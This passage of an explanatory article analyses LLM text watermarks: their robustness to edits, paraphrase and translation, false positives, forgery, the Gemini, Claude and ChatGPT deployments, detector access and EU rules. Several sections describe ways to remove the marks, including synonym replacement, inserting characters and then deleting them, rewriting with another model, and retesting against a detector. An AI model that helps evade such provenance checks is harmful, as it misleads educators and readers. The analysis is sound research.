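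| Preceding tokens used (h) | Positions surviving 10% edits | Positions surviving 25% edits | Detection rate after 10% edits | Detection rate after 25% edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 75% | 85% | 68% |
| 2 | 73% | 42% | 65% | 23% |
| 4 | 59% | 24% | 45% | 7% |
| OpenAI's measurements | | | 66% | 17% |

If each edit destroyed only its own token's mark, the test would still catch 68% of passages after an editor replaced a quarter of the words. The measured rate of 17% is much closer to what we would expect if each token's mark also depended on a short window of preceding tokens. The window's exact length can't be determined from this calculation, partly because one word may be several tokens. Synonym replacement also affects only words that have synonyms, which are often the places where the model had a real choice and the watermark was strongest. Words such as "of" and "the" contribute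 little to the mark and usually remain unchanged.

The first row of the table corresponds to a scheme that ignores the preceding tokens. *Provable Robust Watermarking for AI-Generated Text* proposes such a scheme, which replaces Kirchenbauer and colleagues' changing green lists with a single fixed grouping of the vocabulary, and proves that it withstands a certain amount of editing. But the model then favours the same words everywhere, so someone who collects enough of its output could work out which words these are by comparing their frequencies with those in unmarked text. A longer window of preceding tokens hides the pattern better but makes it more fragile.

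A longer text can compensate for editing, but it must be much longer. In Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee's analysis, the evidence for a watermark is proportional to the length of the text times the square of the share of positions that keep their mark. If half as many positions survive, the text must be four times as long to provide the same evidence. OpenAI's two results for edited passages correspond to surviving shares of roughly 73% and 37%. By this rule, a 1,200-word essay with a quarter of its words replaced would be about as detectable as a 300-word passage with a tenth replaced, so the test would catch about two thirds of these essays.

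A better test could recover some of the lost detection. OpenAI's test adds up all the token scores. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee propose counting how many tokens score above each of several cut-offs and looking for an excess at any of them. They prove that when a fixed share of the text keeps its mark, the chance of missing the watermark shrinks faster with length under their test than under OpenAI's. Their test uses the same key and token scores, so OpenAI could adopt it without changing the watermark. The proof so far covers only long texts in which no window of preceding tokens repeats.

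### High AUROC and low detection rates

Watermarks look much sturdier in other experiments than in OpenAI's. Wang and Li deleted each word of a watermarked text with 15% probability and, in a separate test, inserted random tokens amounting to 15% of its length. They used the same edits for every scheme. AUROC stayed above 0.95 for ByteMark (their own scheme), SynthID-Text, green lists and one other scheme. Only a fifth scheme did worse.

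A test with an AUROC of 0.95 can still have a mediocre detection rate. If scores follow bell curves with equal spread, this AUROC puts the averages of marked and unmarked text 2.33 standard deviations apart. A threshold that allows 1% false positives is also 2.33 standard deviations above the unmarked average, so the test would catch half of the marked texts. Even a detection rate of 17%, as for textGrain after the heavier edits, would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.83.

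Wang and Li warn that a high AUROC after editing does not imply a high detection rate at a threshold set on clean text. Some of their results are strong by both measures, though. ByteMark's AUROC on text from Pythia, a family of open-weight models, was 0.9994 after the deletions and 0.9976 after the insertions. By the same bell-curve calculation, an AUROC of 0.9976 corresponds to a detection rate of about 95% at 1% false positives.

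They also suggest a different test for possibly edited text, which searches for the stretch with the strongest signal instead of scoring the whole document. This should help most when marked and human text are mixed. Suppose a student pastes a marked 400-token passage into an essay of 4,000 tokens. A test that would catch the passage alone 92% of the time would catch it only 13% of the time when scoring the whole essay, because the student's own words add noise but no signal. If the tester instead divides the essay into ten sections and allows 0.1% false positives for each, the total false positive rate stays at about 1%. The test would then find the passage about 74% of the time, if the passage falls entirely within one section.

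### Paraphrase and translation

The first experiments on paraphrased watermarks date from 2023. Sadasivan and colleagues reported that a paraphrasing program reduced detection of a green-list watermark from 97% to 80%. Kirchenbauer and colleagues replied with a study in which people and language models rewrote watermarked text. With GPT-3.5 and purpose-built paraphrasers, AUROC stayed above 0.85 at 200 tokens. For text paraphrased by people, the test needed an average of about 800 tokens (600 words) to detect the watermark at a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000.

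That is a far stricter standard than OpenAI's 1%. The mark could survive because paraphrasers tend to reuse phrases from the original, and each reused phrase longer than the window of preceding tokens keeps some watermarked positions intact. With enough text, these positions add up to a detectable signal. A thorough rewrite leaves fewer of them, and a translation leaves none, because every token is new.

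OpenAI's statements about its earlier watermark fit this account. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI has a highly accurate ChatGPT text detector but won't release it* (2024), OpenAI said its detector coped well with minor changes such as paraphrasing but struggled with translation and rewriting by another model. OpenAI concluded that bypassing the detector was "trivial". In 2026, 樊 lists rewriting, translation and shortening as reasons why textGrain's test may miss a text. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reports similar warnings from Anthropic about using Claude's watermark on text that is too short, heavily rewritten or mixed with other writing.

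Rewriting text with a second model may replace one watermark with another. If someone has Gemini rewrite a ChatGPT answer, OpenAI's watermark may disappear, but Google's software will add its own. A tester with access to both detectors could still learn that a model was involved. If the second model doesn't add a watermark, neither detector will find anything.

Style detectors also lose accuracy on rewritten text, but their results on humanized text can't show whether watermarks are more or less robust than style detectors, because humanizers and synonym replacement change text in different ways. A fair test would run both kinds of detector on the same edited passages at the same false positive rate. Replacing words with synonyms may well leave sentence structure and the order of ideas intact, and a style detector could still use these after the watermark is gone.

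In the interview with 樊, Xiang Li, first author of the textGrain report, suggests combining the watermark test with other statistical signs of machine writing. For now, Li expects textGrain to help mainly against people who copy an answer and pass it on unchanged, and to have little effect against careful rewriting.

### Estimating how much text came from a model

Missed texts also distort estimates of how much writing is AI-generated. Suppose a journal tests 1,000 submissions for one company's watermark, with a false positive rate of 1%, and 100 test positive. If the authors who used the company's model left its text unedited, and the test catches 92% of such texts, about 99 submissions came from the model. If they all replaced a quarter of the words, and the test catches 17% of such texts, the same 100 positive results would mean that about 560 did.

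*Prevalence Bounds for Edited Watermarked Text* (2026) explains that subtracting the expected false positives, a long-known correction, leaves the error from missed texts uncorrected, and that the size of this error depends on how much each user edited. It therefore calculates bounds on prevalence. To do this, the tester has to choose the smallest share of positions that could still carry the mark, as well as limits on how many words users replaced and how confident the model was about its next token. The result applies to only one provider, because the test classifies text from any other company's model as human.

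### Marks in the meaning

A watermark in the choice of words is vulnerable to synonyms, so some researchers want to put the mark in the meaning, which synonyms preserve. In one common design, a small model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings have similar numbers. The key divides the space of possible meanings into favoured and unfavoured regions. The language model drafts a sentence, and if it falls in an unfavoured region, the software has the model write another. A paraphrase should usually fall in the same region as the original.

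The drawback is that a passage has far fewer sentences than tokens. A 300-word passage might have 20. If half of all sentences fall into favoured regions by chance, a test that requires at least 16 of the 20 to be favoured has a false positive rate of 0.6%. Suppose the provider puts every sentence into a favoured region, which takes two drafts per sentence on average. If 90% of the sentences stay in favoured regions after a paraphrase, the test catches 96% of passages. If 80% do, it catches only 63%. The mark can withstand far more rewording than a token-level one, but it needs a reliable measure of meaning, and merging or splitting sentences disturbs it.

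Li says the other main research direction is watermarking at the level of meaning, which might capture a text's logic and structure, but warns that both directions face practical difficulties. Zhang and colleagues' impossibility theorem also covers meaning-level watermarks.

### Watermarks on text that people wrote

A model may also edit text that a person wrote. Axios reports Anthropic's warning that a text may test positive even if Claude only proofread, formatted or translated it. 樊 gives the same warning about OpenAI's models, even if they polished only a sentence or two. Li explains that current watermarks track the statistical relation between words and key, and cannot show whether the model or the person supplied the ideas.

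How often this happens should depend on how much the model rewrites. A model that copies a sentence from a draft has almost no choice of words, so the copied tokens carry almost no mark. Suppose a model using Aaronson's scheme returns a 400-token text in which it chooses 20 tokens freely, each with as much entropy as the word after "The weather was", and copies the rest. At a 1% threshold, the text would test positive about 8% of the time. With 100 free choices, it would test positive about 99% of the time. Light proofreading would therefore seldom trigger the test, but translation nearly always would, because the model chooses every word.

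These figures come from an invented case, and the true rate may be quite different. Nemecek and colleagues report that nobody knows how often deployed watermarks cause detectors to attribute human writing to a model. To find out, they write, researchers would need to compare a detector's results on text generated by a model and on human text lightly edited by that model.

Someone could also plant a watermark to discredit an author or to blame a company for something its model never wrote. Sadasivan and colleagues warned in 2023 that people might infer a watermark's pattern from a model's output and reproduce it in their own writing. A fixed grouping, which favours the same words everywhere, withstands editing best but is also the easiest to imitate.

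Some forgeries are possible even if the pattern stays secret, because a robust watermark has to survive small edits and a small edit can reverse the meaning of a text. If the test scores each token using the four before it, changing one word in a 400-token passage damages only five positions, and by the bell-curve estimate the detection rate falls from 92% to 91%. If that change turned a recommendation against a drug into one for it, the passage would still test positive for the provider's watermark, although the provider's model had given the opposite advice.

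## Watermarks in use in Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all now watermark text that ordinary users receive. They mark different text, and they let different people test for the mark:

| Provider | Since | Text that carries the mark | Who can test a text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2024 | Gemini's answers | Not the public |
| Anthropic | August 2026 | Claude's answers, worldwide | Approved organisations and some business customers |
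| OpenAI | October 2026 | ChatGPT and Codex text for eligible users in the EU, and text from API customers who switch the mark on | Approved researchers and expert organisations |

Google first used its text watermark, SynthID-Text, in the Gemini app and website, as The Decoder reported. By August 2026 all of Gemini's text models used it, according to Aaronson. Google also released the software as open source, so other developers can watermark their own models' text, but they can't use it to test Gemini's text without Google's key.

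Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text. In *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the company promises that every model launched in the EU on or after August 2, 2026 will have a watermark from its first day. It is also adding the mark to older models, and its list now has 19 entries, going back to Claude Opus 3. The mark appears in the Claude apps, in the coding tool Claude Code, and in text that other companies' software gets through Anthropic's API. It also appears when customers use Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

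The law firm Barnes & Thornburg notes that users cannot turn the mark off on the new models. Anthropic warns that on six of the older models, the mark may be unreliable if a developer changes the temperature or either of two settings that exclude unlikely tokens. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that the company marks text to comply with an EU law, and does so worldwide because it doesn't yet have a durable way to limit the mark to one region.

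OpenAI limited its text watermark by region. On October 5, 2026, it said that eligible users of ChatGPT and its coding assistant Codex in the EU would start getting watermarked text over the following weeks, on both free and paid plans. Elsewhere, ChatGPT's text stays unmarked by default. API customers in any country can turn the watermark on for certain models, but it is off by default. Rijo points out that OpenAI's documents don't list those models or the conditions that make a ChatGPT user's text eligible. The same request to the same model may therefore produce a marked essay for a student in Berlin and an unmarked one for a student in Boston.

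### Google's public detector does not check text

Accounts conflict on whether Google's detector is open to the public. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, wrote in August 2026 that Google had shipped a public detector more than two years earlier. Aaronson wrote the same month that Google had heavily restricted who could detect the mark, so the mark was of limited use to his academic colleagues.

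Aaronson is right about text. When Google introduced its detection website in 2025, its *SynthID Detector* listed "piece of text" among the things a user could upload, but only early testers had access, and journalists, media professionals and researchers had to join a waiting list. Google's *SynthID Detector onboarding form* later restricted access to working journalists and verification professionals, and mentioned only images, audio and video.

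Google opened the website to everyone on October 7, 2026, as Kohli (2026) announced in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*. Anyone can now use it to check an image, a video or an audio file, according to Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID*. Simons (2026), in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*, gives the same list and adds that the website recognises marks from OpenAI, NVIDIA and the Korean company Kakao. OpenAI also lets anyone check images and audio, but neither company offers the public a way to check text.

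### The trial on 20 million Gemini responses

Before Anthropic or OpenAI marked any text, Google DeepMind had tested whether users noticed the difference. Its *Nature* paper describes the trial, and 404 Media's *Anthropic’s Text Watermarking Proves AI Companies Do Not Care at All* quotes the description at length. Google sent a random fraction of Gemini queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to the same model without the watermark. Users could rate any answer thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Over about 20 million responses, the share of ratings that were thumbs-up differed by 0.01% between the two versions. Anthropic relies on this result and adds that the differences were not statistically significant.

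Because users were given one version or the other at random, a real difference in ratings would be evidence that the watermark had an effect. The smallest difference the trial could have detected depends on the number of ratings, which is lower than the number of responses because most people never click either button. Suppose that users rated 1% of responses and that 70% of the ratings were positive. Each version would have about 100,000 ratings, and chance alone would typically produce a gap of 0.2 percentage points between their shares of positive ratings. The trial could then detect a drop of one point but not a drop of a tenth of a point.

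Ratings also measure only some kinds of quality. Someone who asks Gemini how a poison works wants a correct and clear answer, and will probably rate it the same whether it uses "respiratory failure" or "cessation of breathing", a pair of phrases 404 Media found in the paper's examples. The trial is therefore good evidence that the watermark did not make Gemini noticeably less useful, but weak evidence about style. It provides no evidence about whether repeated answers to the same question became more alike, because people rate one answer at a time.

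Google DeepMind also had people compare marked and unmarked answers side by side, and they saw no difference in quality. 404 Media objects that the people who judge such text are data scientists or users who want a machine to write for them, rather than people who care about writing. The choice of judges can matter. In Chakrabarty and colleagues' study, readers with creative writing degrees strongly preferred human excerpts to machine ones, while other readers did not. A blind comparison of marked and unmarked drafts by professional editors would answer the objection better than another 20 million thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings from users.

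### The dispute over quality

Anthropic explained that after "The weather today was cold and", Claude might write "overcast" or "grey", and that the reader usually won't much mind which. This example set off a public argument in August 2026.

404 Media took this as proof that the company regards words as interchangeable. A human writer has reasons for preferring "grey", even if the writer can't always name them. 404 Media concedes that it mainly objects to machine-written prose in general, watermarked or not.

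John Gruber, who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball, called the watermark a perversion of writing and explained why more fully in *Follow-Up Thoughts on Watermarking Schemes for AI-Generated Text*. He accepts that models need some randomness, because always choosing the most probable word makes the prose worse. But he argues that this randomness is there to improve the text, whereas a watermark's randomness has another purpose and so must make the text at least slightly worse. He also cites Anthropic's admission that code carries less of the mark because it often has to be exact. In his view, good prose has to be exact too, and the only difference is that readers can make sense of sloppy sentences while computers can't run sloppy code.

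Aaronson replies that before the random draw there are only possible answers with their probabilities, so the watermark has no original text to spoil. The user gets one of those answers either way. Goedecke gives an example in *AI text watermarking is not a big deal*. If Claude gives "overcast" a probability of 80% and "grey" 20%, users will get "grey" 20% of the time with or without the watermark. Mowshowitz adds that anyone can see the randomness by asking the same question again.

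This defence holds even if Anthropic's critics are right that "overcast" and "grey" aren't equally good. If the model gives the better word a high probability, a distortion-free watermark preserves that probability. If the model gives the two words similar probabilities, it will often pick the worse one with or without a watermark. The law firm ArentFox Schiff repeats the objection in *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words*, warning that the model will sometimes choose a less precise word because the watermark favours it. That is true of single draws, but over many keys the watermark replaces a worse word with a better one as often as the reverse.

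Only a comparison of many answers can show whether watermarked answers are worse on average than unmarked ones. A pair of the examples Gruber asks for couldn't prove it, because any two answers will differ, even if neither is watermarked.

The objection holds for some watermarks. A reader of Aaronson's blog traced Gruber's view to a web page that demonstrates green lists, which change the model's probabilities even on average. OpenAI's textGrain is designed to give up some variety between answers. But neither fact is evidence against SynthID-Text, the method Claude's watermark uses. Anthropic says its internal tests found no effect on the content, creativity or readability of Claude's text, though it gives no figures.

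Some critics would object even to a watermark that didn't reduce quality. Mowshowitz quotes Eleanor Berger, who isn't worried about quality but doesn't want a service she pays for to alter its output for purposes other than hers. She says she would be drawn towards open models if this happened more often. Mowshowitz replies that companies already make countless decisions about a model that are unrelated to what a particular customer wants. Gruber's main complaint apart from quality is that the companies keep the keys secret, so users can't check their own text for watermarks.

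### What a positive or negative result shows

A positive result is evidence that the provider's model generated many of the words, but not that it supplied the ideas. A paper that a researcher wrote and Claude translated carries a full watermark. An essay that a student wrote in their own words has no watermark, even if Claude supplied the thesis, the outline and all the evidence.

Anthropic says its test cannot distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited. Someone may also have changed the text or combined it with other material after Claude produced it. Mowshowitz notes that his posts will carry some of the mark because he quotes Claude and people who use it. A detector can't identify the marked sentences as quotations.

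Mike Masnick, who runs the technology site Techdirt, worries about how people will use such a result. Non-native speakers and some disabled people have good reasons to let a model rework their sentences, and labeling their work only as "some AI was used" groups them with people who cheat. Mowshowitz agrees that this is a disadvantage compared with Pangram, which he believes seldom flags text that a model has only lightly edited. But in the test of lightly edited abstracts, Pangram flagged at least 64% of them. A watermark may be more lenient than Pangram toward light proofreading, because the writer's own words carry no mark.

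A negative result still can't show that a person wrote the text, because it may have come from, for example, ChatGPT outside the EU or a model that had no watermark yet. Mowshowitz's main worry is that people who deliberately remove a watermark will use the negative result as a defence. He expects few to bother, and thinks removing the mark would be far more damning evidence of intent than using AI, but that only helps if somebody can prove the removal.

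### Rare marks and many keys

A positive result is more reliable when marked texts are more common among those tested. Suppose a university tests 1,000 essays for one provider's watermark, with a detection rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 1%, the rates OpenAI gives for short passages. If 100 of the essays carry the mark, the test correctly flags 80 of them and wrongly flags 9 of the other 900. If only 10 carry it, the test correctly flags 8 and wrongly flags about 10, so more than half of the flags are wrong.

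| Marked essays in 1,000 | False positive rate | Detection rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 80% | 80 | 9 | 90% |
| 10 | 1% | 80% | 8 | about 10 | 45% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 53% | about 5 | about 1 | 84% |

The last row uses a stricter threshold and estimates the new detection rate from bell curves. With that threshold, the university misses more of the marked essays but can trust a flag much more. The number of marked essays is quite likely to be low even where many students use AI, because each test looks for only one company's mark and students may use several companies' models.

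The strength of the signal also matters. A long essay may score so far above the threshold that an unmarked essay would match it by chance only once in a billion tries, and then it hardly matters how rare marked essays are. Mowshowitz is probably thinking of such cases when he predicts that errors will be very rare. But a user can only distinguish these cases from borderline ones if the detector shows the score. According to Rijo, OpenAI's detector shows only whether it found a watermark.

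In the university's first case, 20 of the 911 essays that test negative carry the mark. A negative result therefore lowers the chance that an essay carries this provider's mark from 10% to about 2%. It doesn't help determine whether another company's model wrote the essay.

To cover other companies' models, the university would have to test for their marks too, and every extra test is another chance of a false positive. If it tests one human essay against the keys of 20 providers, at a false positive rate of 1% each, and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false flag is

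1 − 0.99²⁰ = 0.18

or 18%. Out of 1,000 honest essays, about 180 would match some provider. To bring the total back to 1%, each test would need a false positive rate of about 0.05%. By the bell-curve estimate, that would lower the detection rate for a 200-token passage from 80% to about 45%.

The number of keys could also grow if companies changed them regularly. A reader of Aaronson's blog suggested this so that a match would also show roughly when the model wrote the text, and Aaronson found the idea interesting. With 20 providers and 12 monthly keys each, a tester would run 240 tests per essay. If each test had a 1% false positive rate, the chance of at least one false flag would be 91%.

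False positives also make it hard to use watermarks to spy on users. Some people suspected that a company could give each user a separate key and try every key on a text to find out who had generated it. Goedecke thinks this would be too expensive and would match several people at once. With 300 million users and a false positive rate of one in a million, an unmarked text would match about 300 users' keys. Anthropic says its watermark contains nothing that could identify a user, an organisation or a chat.

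Google's website already checks images for several companies' marks, so Gruber goes too far in concluding that there can't be a single detector for all models. A similar service for text is possible if companies share their keys with it or run tests on its behalf, but it would need much stricter thresholds than a detector for one company.

### Who may run the test

Most people who want to know where a text came from can't check it for any of these watermarks. Anthropic's detector is still in private preview, although Aaronson had understood in August that anyone would be able to check for Claude's mark. Anthropic accepts applications from organisations such as regulators, police forces, news media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, schools and universities, and civil society groups in the EU. It also admits some businesses that need to check their own Claude output, and plans to widen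 access over time. OpenAI decides on applications case by case.

Aaronson, who invented one of the main watermarking methods, says academics have been "begging" for a way to tell whether students used AI. For now, he mainly sends them to Pangram, a detector that doesn't use watermarks. Detection may still come to depend on watermarks one day.

OpenAI says its restrictions are needed because detection can miss watermarks and produce false positives, and it describes text watermarking and detection as early technologies with significant limitations. The worry is reasonable, because a teacher who doesn't know about base rates or translations could easily misread a positive result. But anyone can already use style detectors, whose results are just as easy to misread. Withholding the watermark test therefore doesn't prevent accusations based on misread results, and it may leave teachers with less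 evidence.

An open detector also helps people who want to remove the mark. In OpenAI's editing test, replacing a tenth of the words hid the watermark in about a third of the passages. A student with access to the detector can keep changing words and retesting the essay until the result is negative, instead of handing it in without knowing whether the mark is gone. Mowshowitz expects somebody to automate this by training a tool against the detector's results.

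He answers his own objection by saying that everyone can already do the same with Pangram, but almost nobody does, and people "just… get caught". That is plausible for students in a hurry, but less so for companies that sell humanizers, which have good reason to test their products on every detector they can reach. Google's public detector for images, video and audio bars bulk queries, according to Rijo's *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (2026). A similar limit on a text detector would hinder automated searches but would hardly affect a student with one essay.

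Mowshowitz suggests that open access would also let writers who worry about a false accusation check their work before they publish it. At present, nobody can do this without the companies' approval.

### Marks that anyone can check

*Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models*, by Fairoze, Garg and colleagues, describes two problems that remain even when the provider runs a detector open to anyone. The tester has to send the text to the provider, and may not want to if it is a summary of somebody's medical record. The provider may also have an interest in the result, so a court that wants to know whether a company's model produced a harmful text can't simply take the company's word.

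Publishing the key would solve both problems, but it would also let anyone put the mark on text the model never wrote, because the same key is used to add the mark and to test for it. Fairoze and colleagues warn that an attacker could produce so much falsely marked text that a positive result would no longer mean anything.

Their solution borrows from digital signatures, which use a pair of keys. The provider keeps a private key for signing and publishes another that can check signatures but not create them. The watermark hides such a signature in the text:

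1. The model writes the opening of its answer in the ordinary way, with no mark.
2. The software condenses the opening into a short code and signs the code with the private key. It then adds some redundant bits, so that a tester can correct errors later, and scrambles the result. This gives a string of zeros and ones.
3. The model writes the rest in blocks of a few tokens. A public function turns each block into a 0 or a 1. If a block gives the wrong digit, the model writes another until it gets the right one.
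4. To test the text, anyone can read the digits back from the blocks, unscramble and correct them, and use the public key to check whether the signature fits the opening.

Predictable text is a problem here too. After "The largest carnivore of the Cretaceous period was the Tyrannosaurus", the next word is almost certainly "Rex", and if that gives the wrong digit, there is no natural alternative. The software then leaves the wrong digit in place, and the tester can correct it using the redundant bits, provided there aren't too many wrong digits.

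Fairoze and colleagues prove that false positives practically never occur and that nobody without the private key can forge a mark, except by copying a long stretch of text that already has one. A tester could therefore check 20 providers' signatures and still have almost no chance of a false flag, which removes the problem of many keys.

The scheme needs longer texts than a statistical watermark does, and editing breaks it more easily. Every word adds a little evidence of a statistical watermark, whereas a signature can be checked only if nearly all of its digits are recovered. If the signature had 400 digits and each took a block of five tokens, the marked part would run to 2,000 tokens, or about 1,500 words, which is longer than many student essays. The scheme guarantees detection only if a long enough run of tokens survives unchanged. Changing a word in every other sentence could break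 all such runs, while a statistical test on a long text might still find enough of the original pattern.

A public test also gives would-be evaders everything an open detector would, with unlimited tries. They could run it on their own computers, where the provider could neither notice nor block bulk queries. TextSeal2's option of publishing one key and keeping the other private is a compromise. Anyone could forge or remove the part of the mark that the public test detects, but the provider could still look for the rest with its private key.

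## Why companies held back from watermarking and what the law now requires

OpenAI had a working text watermark about three years before it marked ChatGPT's answers. Aaronson worked out the scheme there in the fall of 2022, and his colleague Hendrik Kirchner implemented and tested it. In August 2024 The Wall Street Journal reported that the tool had been ready for about a year. Releasing it was "just a matter of pressing a button", according to The Decoder's account of that story.

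### OpenAI's reasons

OpenAI explained its reasons that month in an update to *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024). The update said the watermark was weak against translation and rewriting by another model. It also described a simpler trick, in which a user asks ChatGPT to put a special character between every two words and then deletes the characters. Deleting them changes every token's neighbours, so the test uses the wrong numbers.

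OpenAI also worried about people who write in a second language and use ChatGPT to improve their English. The detectors in Liang and colleagues' study wrongly flagged second-language writers because of their style. A watermark test would correctly flag those who used AI, but readers might then think less of their work even if the ideas were their own. In *Silent Discrimination*, Xie analysed 1,500 essays from TOEFL, an English test for foreign learners. The essays had three levels of AI help, and Xie concluded that watermarks could disproportionately affect international students.

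Another concern was the number of texts to be tested. At a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, testing ten million unmarked documents would wrongly flag 10,000 of them. OpenAI also said it had put images and audio first because they were widely considered riskier than text.

textGrain, the watermark that OpenAI introduced in October 2026, has the same weaknesses. It fails on translated or thoroughly rewritten text, and it marks essays that ChatGPT has only polished, so something else must have changed OpenAI's mind.

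Aaronson says that OpenAI's leaders worried mostly that customers would dislike the watermark and leave for a model without one. The company had some evidence for this. Willison (2024), a programmer who blogs about language models, quotes the Journal's figures from two surveys that OpenAI ran in April 2023. People worldwide supported a tool for detecting AI text by four to one. But among ChatGPT users, 69% thought such technology would lead to false accusations, and nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a rival didn't.

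Some reports, such as The Independent's *OpenAI has built a system that can identify text made by ChatGPT*, give the 30% figure without mentioning the condition that a rival doesn't watermark its text. That condition matters because the published figures don't show how many users would have minded if every company had watermarked its text. The figures also reflect what users said they would do, and fewer might actually have done it.

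### A watermark that no company wants to add alone

Willison concludes that adding a watermark was ineffective and bad for business, because anyone determined to cheat could switch to a model without one. This is a collective-action problem, in which companies may all want a result that none will work towards alone.

Suppose companies A and B offer equally good models. If both mark their text, each gains 2 from greater public trust and from being able to keep generated text out of its training data. If only one marks, customers worth 3 move to the other, and the public benefit is negligible because cheats move too. With these invented numbers, the payoffs are:

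| | B marks | B does not mark |
|---|---|---|
| **A marks** | A gains 2, B gains 2 | A loses 3, B gains 3 |
| **A does not mark** | A gains 3, B loses 3 | Both get 0 |

Whatever B does, A does better by not marking. A gets 3 rather than 2 if B marks, and 0 rather than −3 if B doesn't. The same is true for B, so neither marks and both get 0, although each would get 2 if both marked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

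A fine of 4 for not marking can change the outcome, because marking then becomes the better choice whatever the other company does. A smaller fine of 2 works only if each company has some confidence that the other will mark. If A expected B to mark, it would mark too, gaining 2 instead of 1. Otherwise it would pay the fine and lose 2 rather than mark alone and lose 3.

The table assumes that companies would like everyone to mark their text, but there isn't much evidence of that. Some customers pay for text they can pass off as their own. Businesses may also prefer to use unmarked text in their publicity. Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge told Politico that engagement with media drops significantly once people know AI generated it (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*). If companies would rather nobody marked their text, a legal duty can still make them do it, but it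 overrides their interests instead of helping them cooperate.

Google seems to be an exception, since it began watermarking Gemini's text in 2024, before any legal requirement to do so took effect. But it gave the public no way to test text for the watermark, so a student who used Gemini had little reason to fear it. A watermark that outsiders can't check avoids most of the drawbacks in the table but provides few of the benefits. Google may also have been preparing for the EU's AI law, which was adopted that year.

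Voluntary commitments did little to get AI-generated text watermarked. In the summer of 2023 the White House announced that several companies, including Google and OpenAI, had committed to develop ways of telling users when content is AI-generated, "such as a watermarking system". Columbia Journalism Review contrasts this commitment with OpenAI's unreleased tool. However, the full text of the commitments specified audio and visual content, so OpenAI could leave ChatGPT's writing unmarked without violating them.

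### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificially generated or manipulated. Their methods must be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable (able to work across different companies' systems), but only "as far as this is technically feasible". Providers may take costs and the state of the art into account. The scope rules also cover companies outside the EU that put their systems on the EU market, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke (2026).

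The article does not mention watermarks. *How AI Text Watermarks Work and Where Major Providers Stand* (Hamamoto, 2026) points out that the law's explanatory notes also list metadata, cryptographic proofs, logs and fingerprints (condensed records of content).

The article itself contains two exemptions, which 凤凰网科技's *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026) summarises. One covers systems that only assist with editing and don't substantially change the user's input. The other covers systems that the law authorises to detect or prevent crime.

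The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) interpret the duty more narrowly. According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, they exclude source code, AI translations, editing that doesn't change the meaning, and short outputs such as captions. Reed Smith, another law firm, says they also exclude text that one machine sends to another. The Commission approved the content of the guidelines on July 20, 2026, but explained in a covering note (European Commission, 2026) that they would apply only after formal adoption in all EU languages.

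The exemption for translation could have eased OpenAI's concern about second-language writers. But it may not help those writers, because companies can mark more text than the law requires, and Anthropic marks Claude's translations.

### What the Code of Practice adds for text

*Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, by Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, turns these general requirements into specific commitments. The Code appeared on June 10, 2026, and signing it is voluntary. Companies that sign can rely on its measures to demonstrate compliance. The European Commission explains that a company that doesn't sign must still obey Article 50(2) and show that its own methods are adequate, which each national authority will judge separately.

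The Code requires both digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark for images, audio, video and text inside a file such as a PDF or Word document. Plain text, such as an answer in a chat window, can't carry metadata, so it needs only the watermark.

The Code also lets providers keep logs of what their models write, but a log alone is not enough. Detection without a watermark is not enough either, because the drafters considered it too immature to meet the legal standard. That judgement covers images and audio as well as text, and takes in robustness to deliberate evasion. It is harder to reconcile with Pangram's results on unaltered prose in Desai and colleagues' test. For plain text, the Code makes providers depend on watermarks even if other methods still work. A company may, however, use another technique if it can prove that it works at least as well.

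Text shorter than 200 tokens needs no watermark. Bontcheva and colleagues chose this limit because current methods achieve "at least a basic level of reliability" at that length, and they expect the limit to fall. The standard is modest, since OpenAI's test misses about one in five unedited passages of 200 tokens. The limit also exempts most social media posts and product reviews, where a single operator can do harm with many short texts. If a provider watermarks short texts anyway, a tester could combine them, since twenty 40-token posts from one account contain about as much evidence as one 800-token text.

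The Code sets no minimum detection rate and no maximum false positive rate, so OpenAI's 17% detection rate after changes to a quarter of the words doesn't breach any numerical limit. Signatories must measure their errors on texts of different lengths and subjects, and test robustness to ordinary changes, including synonym replacement, paraphrasing and translation into another language and back. A watermark in the choice of tokens can't survive translation, so no company could meet this list in full, but the duty extends only to what is technically feasible.

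### Who gets a detector under the Code

Signatories must provide a detector free of charge, though companies with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for very heavy use. They must normally give the public access to the detector if the public may see the content. Plain text is an exception because its watermarks are less reliable, so a provider may restrict the detector to verified experts with a legitimate need, such as regulators, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers, and educational institutions.

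This is why Anthropic and OpenAI can comply without opening their text detectors to everyone. Under the Code, a university has a claim to access, but a reader who wonders whether AI wrote a newspaper column does not. The restriction must end when more reliable methods have become standard, but the Code doesn't set a date or a required level of reliability.

Several rules protect the people who use a detector. A company that receives a text for testing must delete it immediately after the test and may not use it for anything else, with narrow exceptions such as preventing abuse. A user can request a signed record of the result. If a company shuts down, it must give its detector to the authorities so that they can still test old texts.

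The Code also addresses the problem of testing one text against many companies' keys. By February 2, 2027, signatories must make their detectors work together. They may adopt a standard method for sending a text to the right detector, build a shared detector, or add a signpost, a publicly readable mark that indicates which company's detector to use.

Testers lose accuracy when they try every key. A signpost showing which key to use could restore much of that accuracy, because they would need only one test. But the signpost must itself survive in a short text, and anyone who can read it can check whether an edit has removed it.

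### Deadlines and signatories

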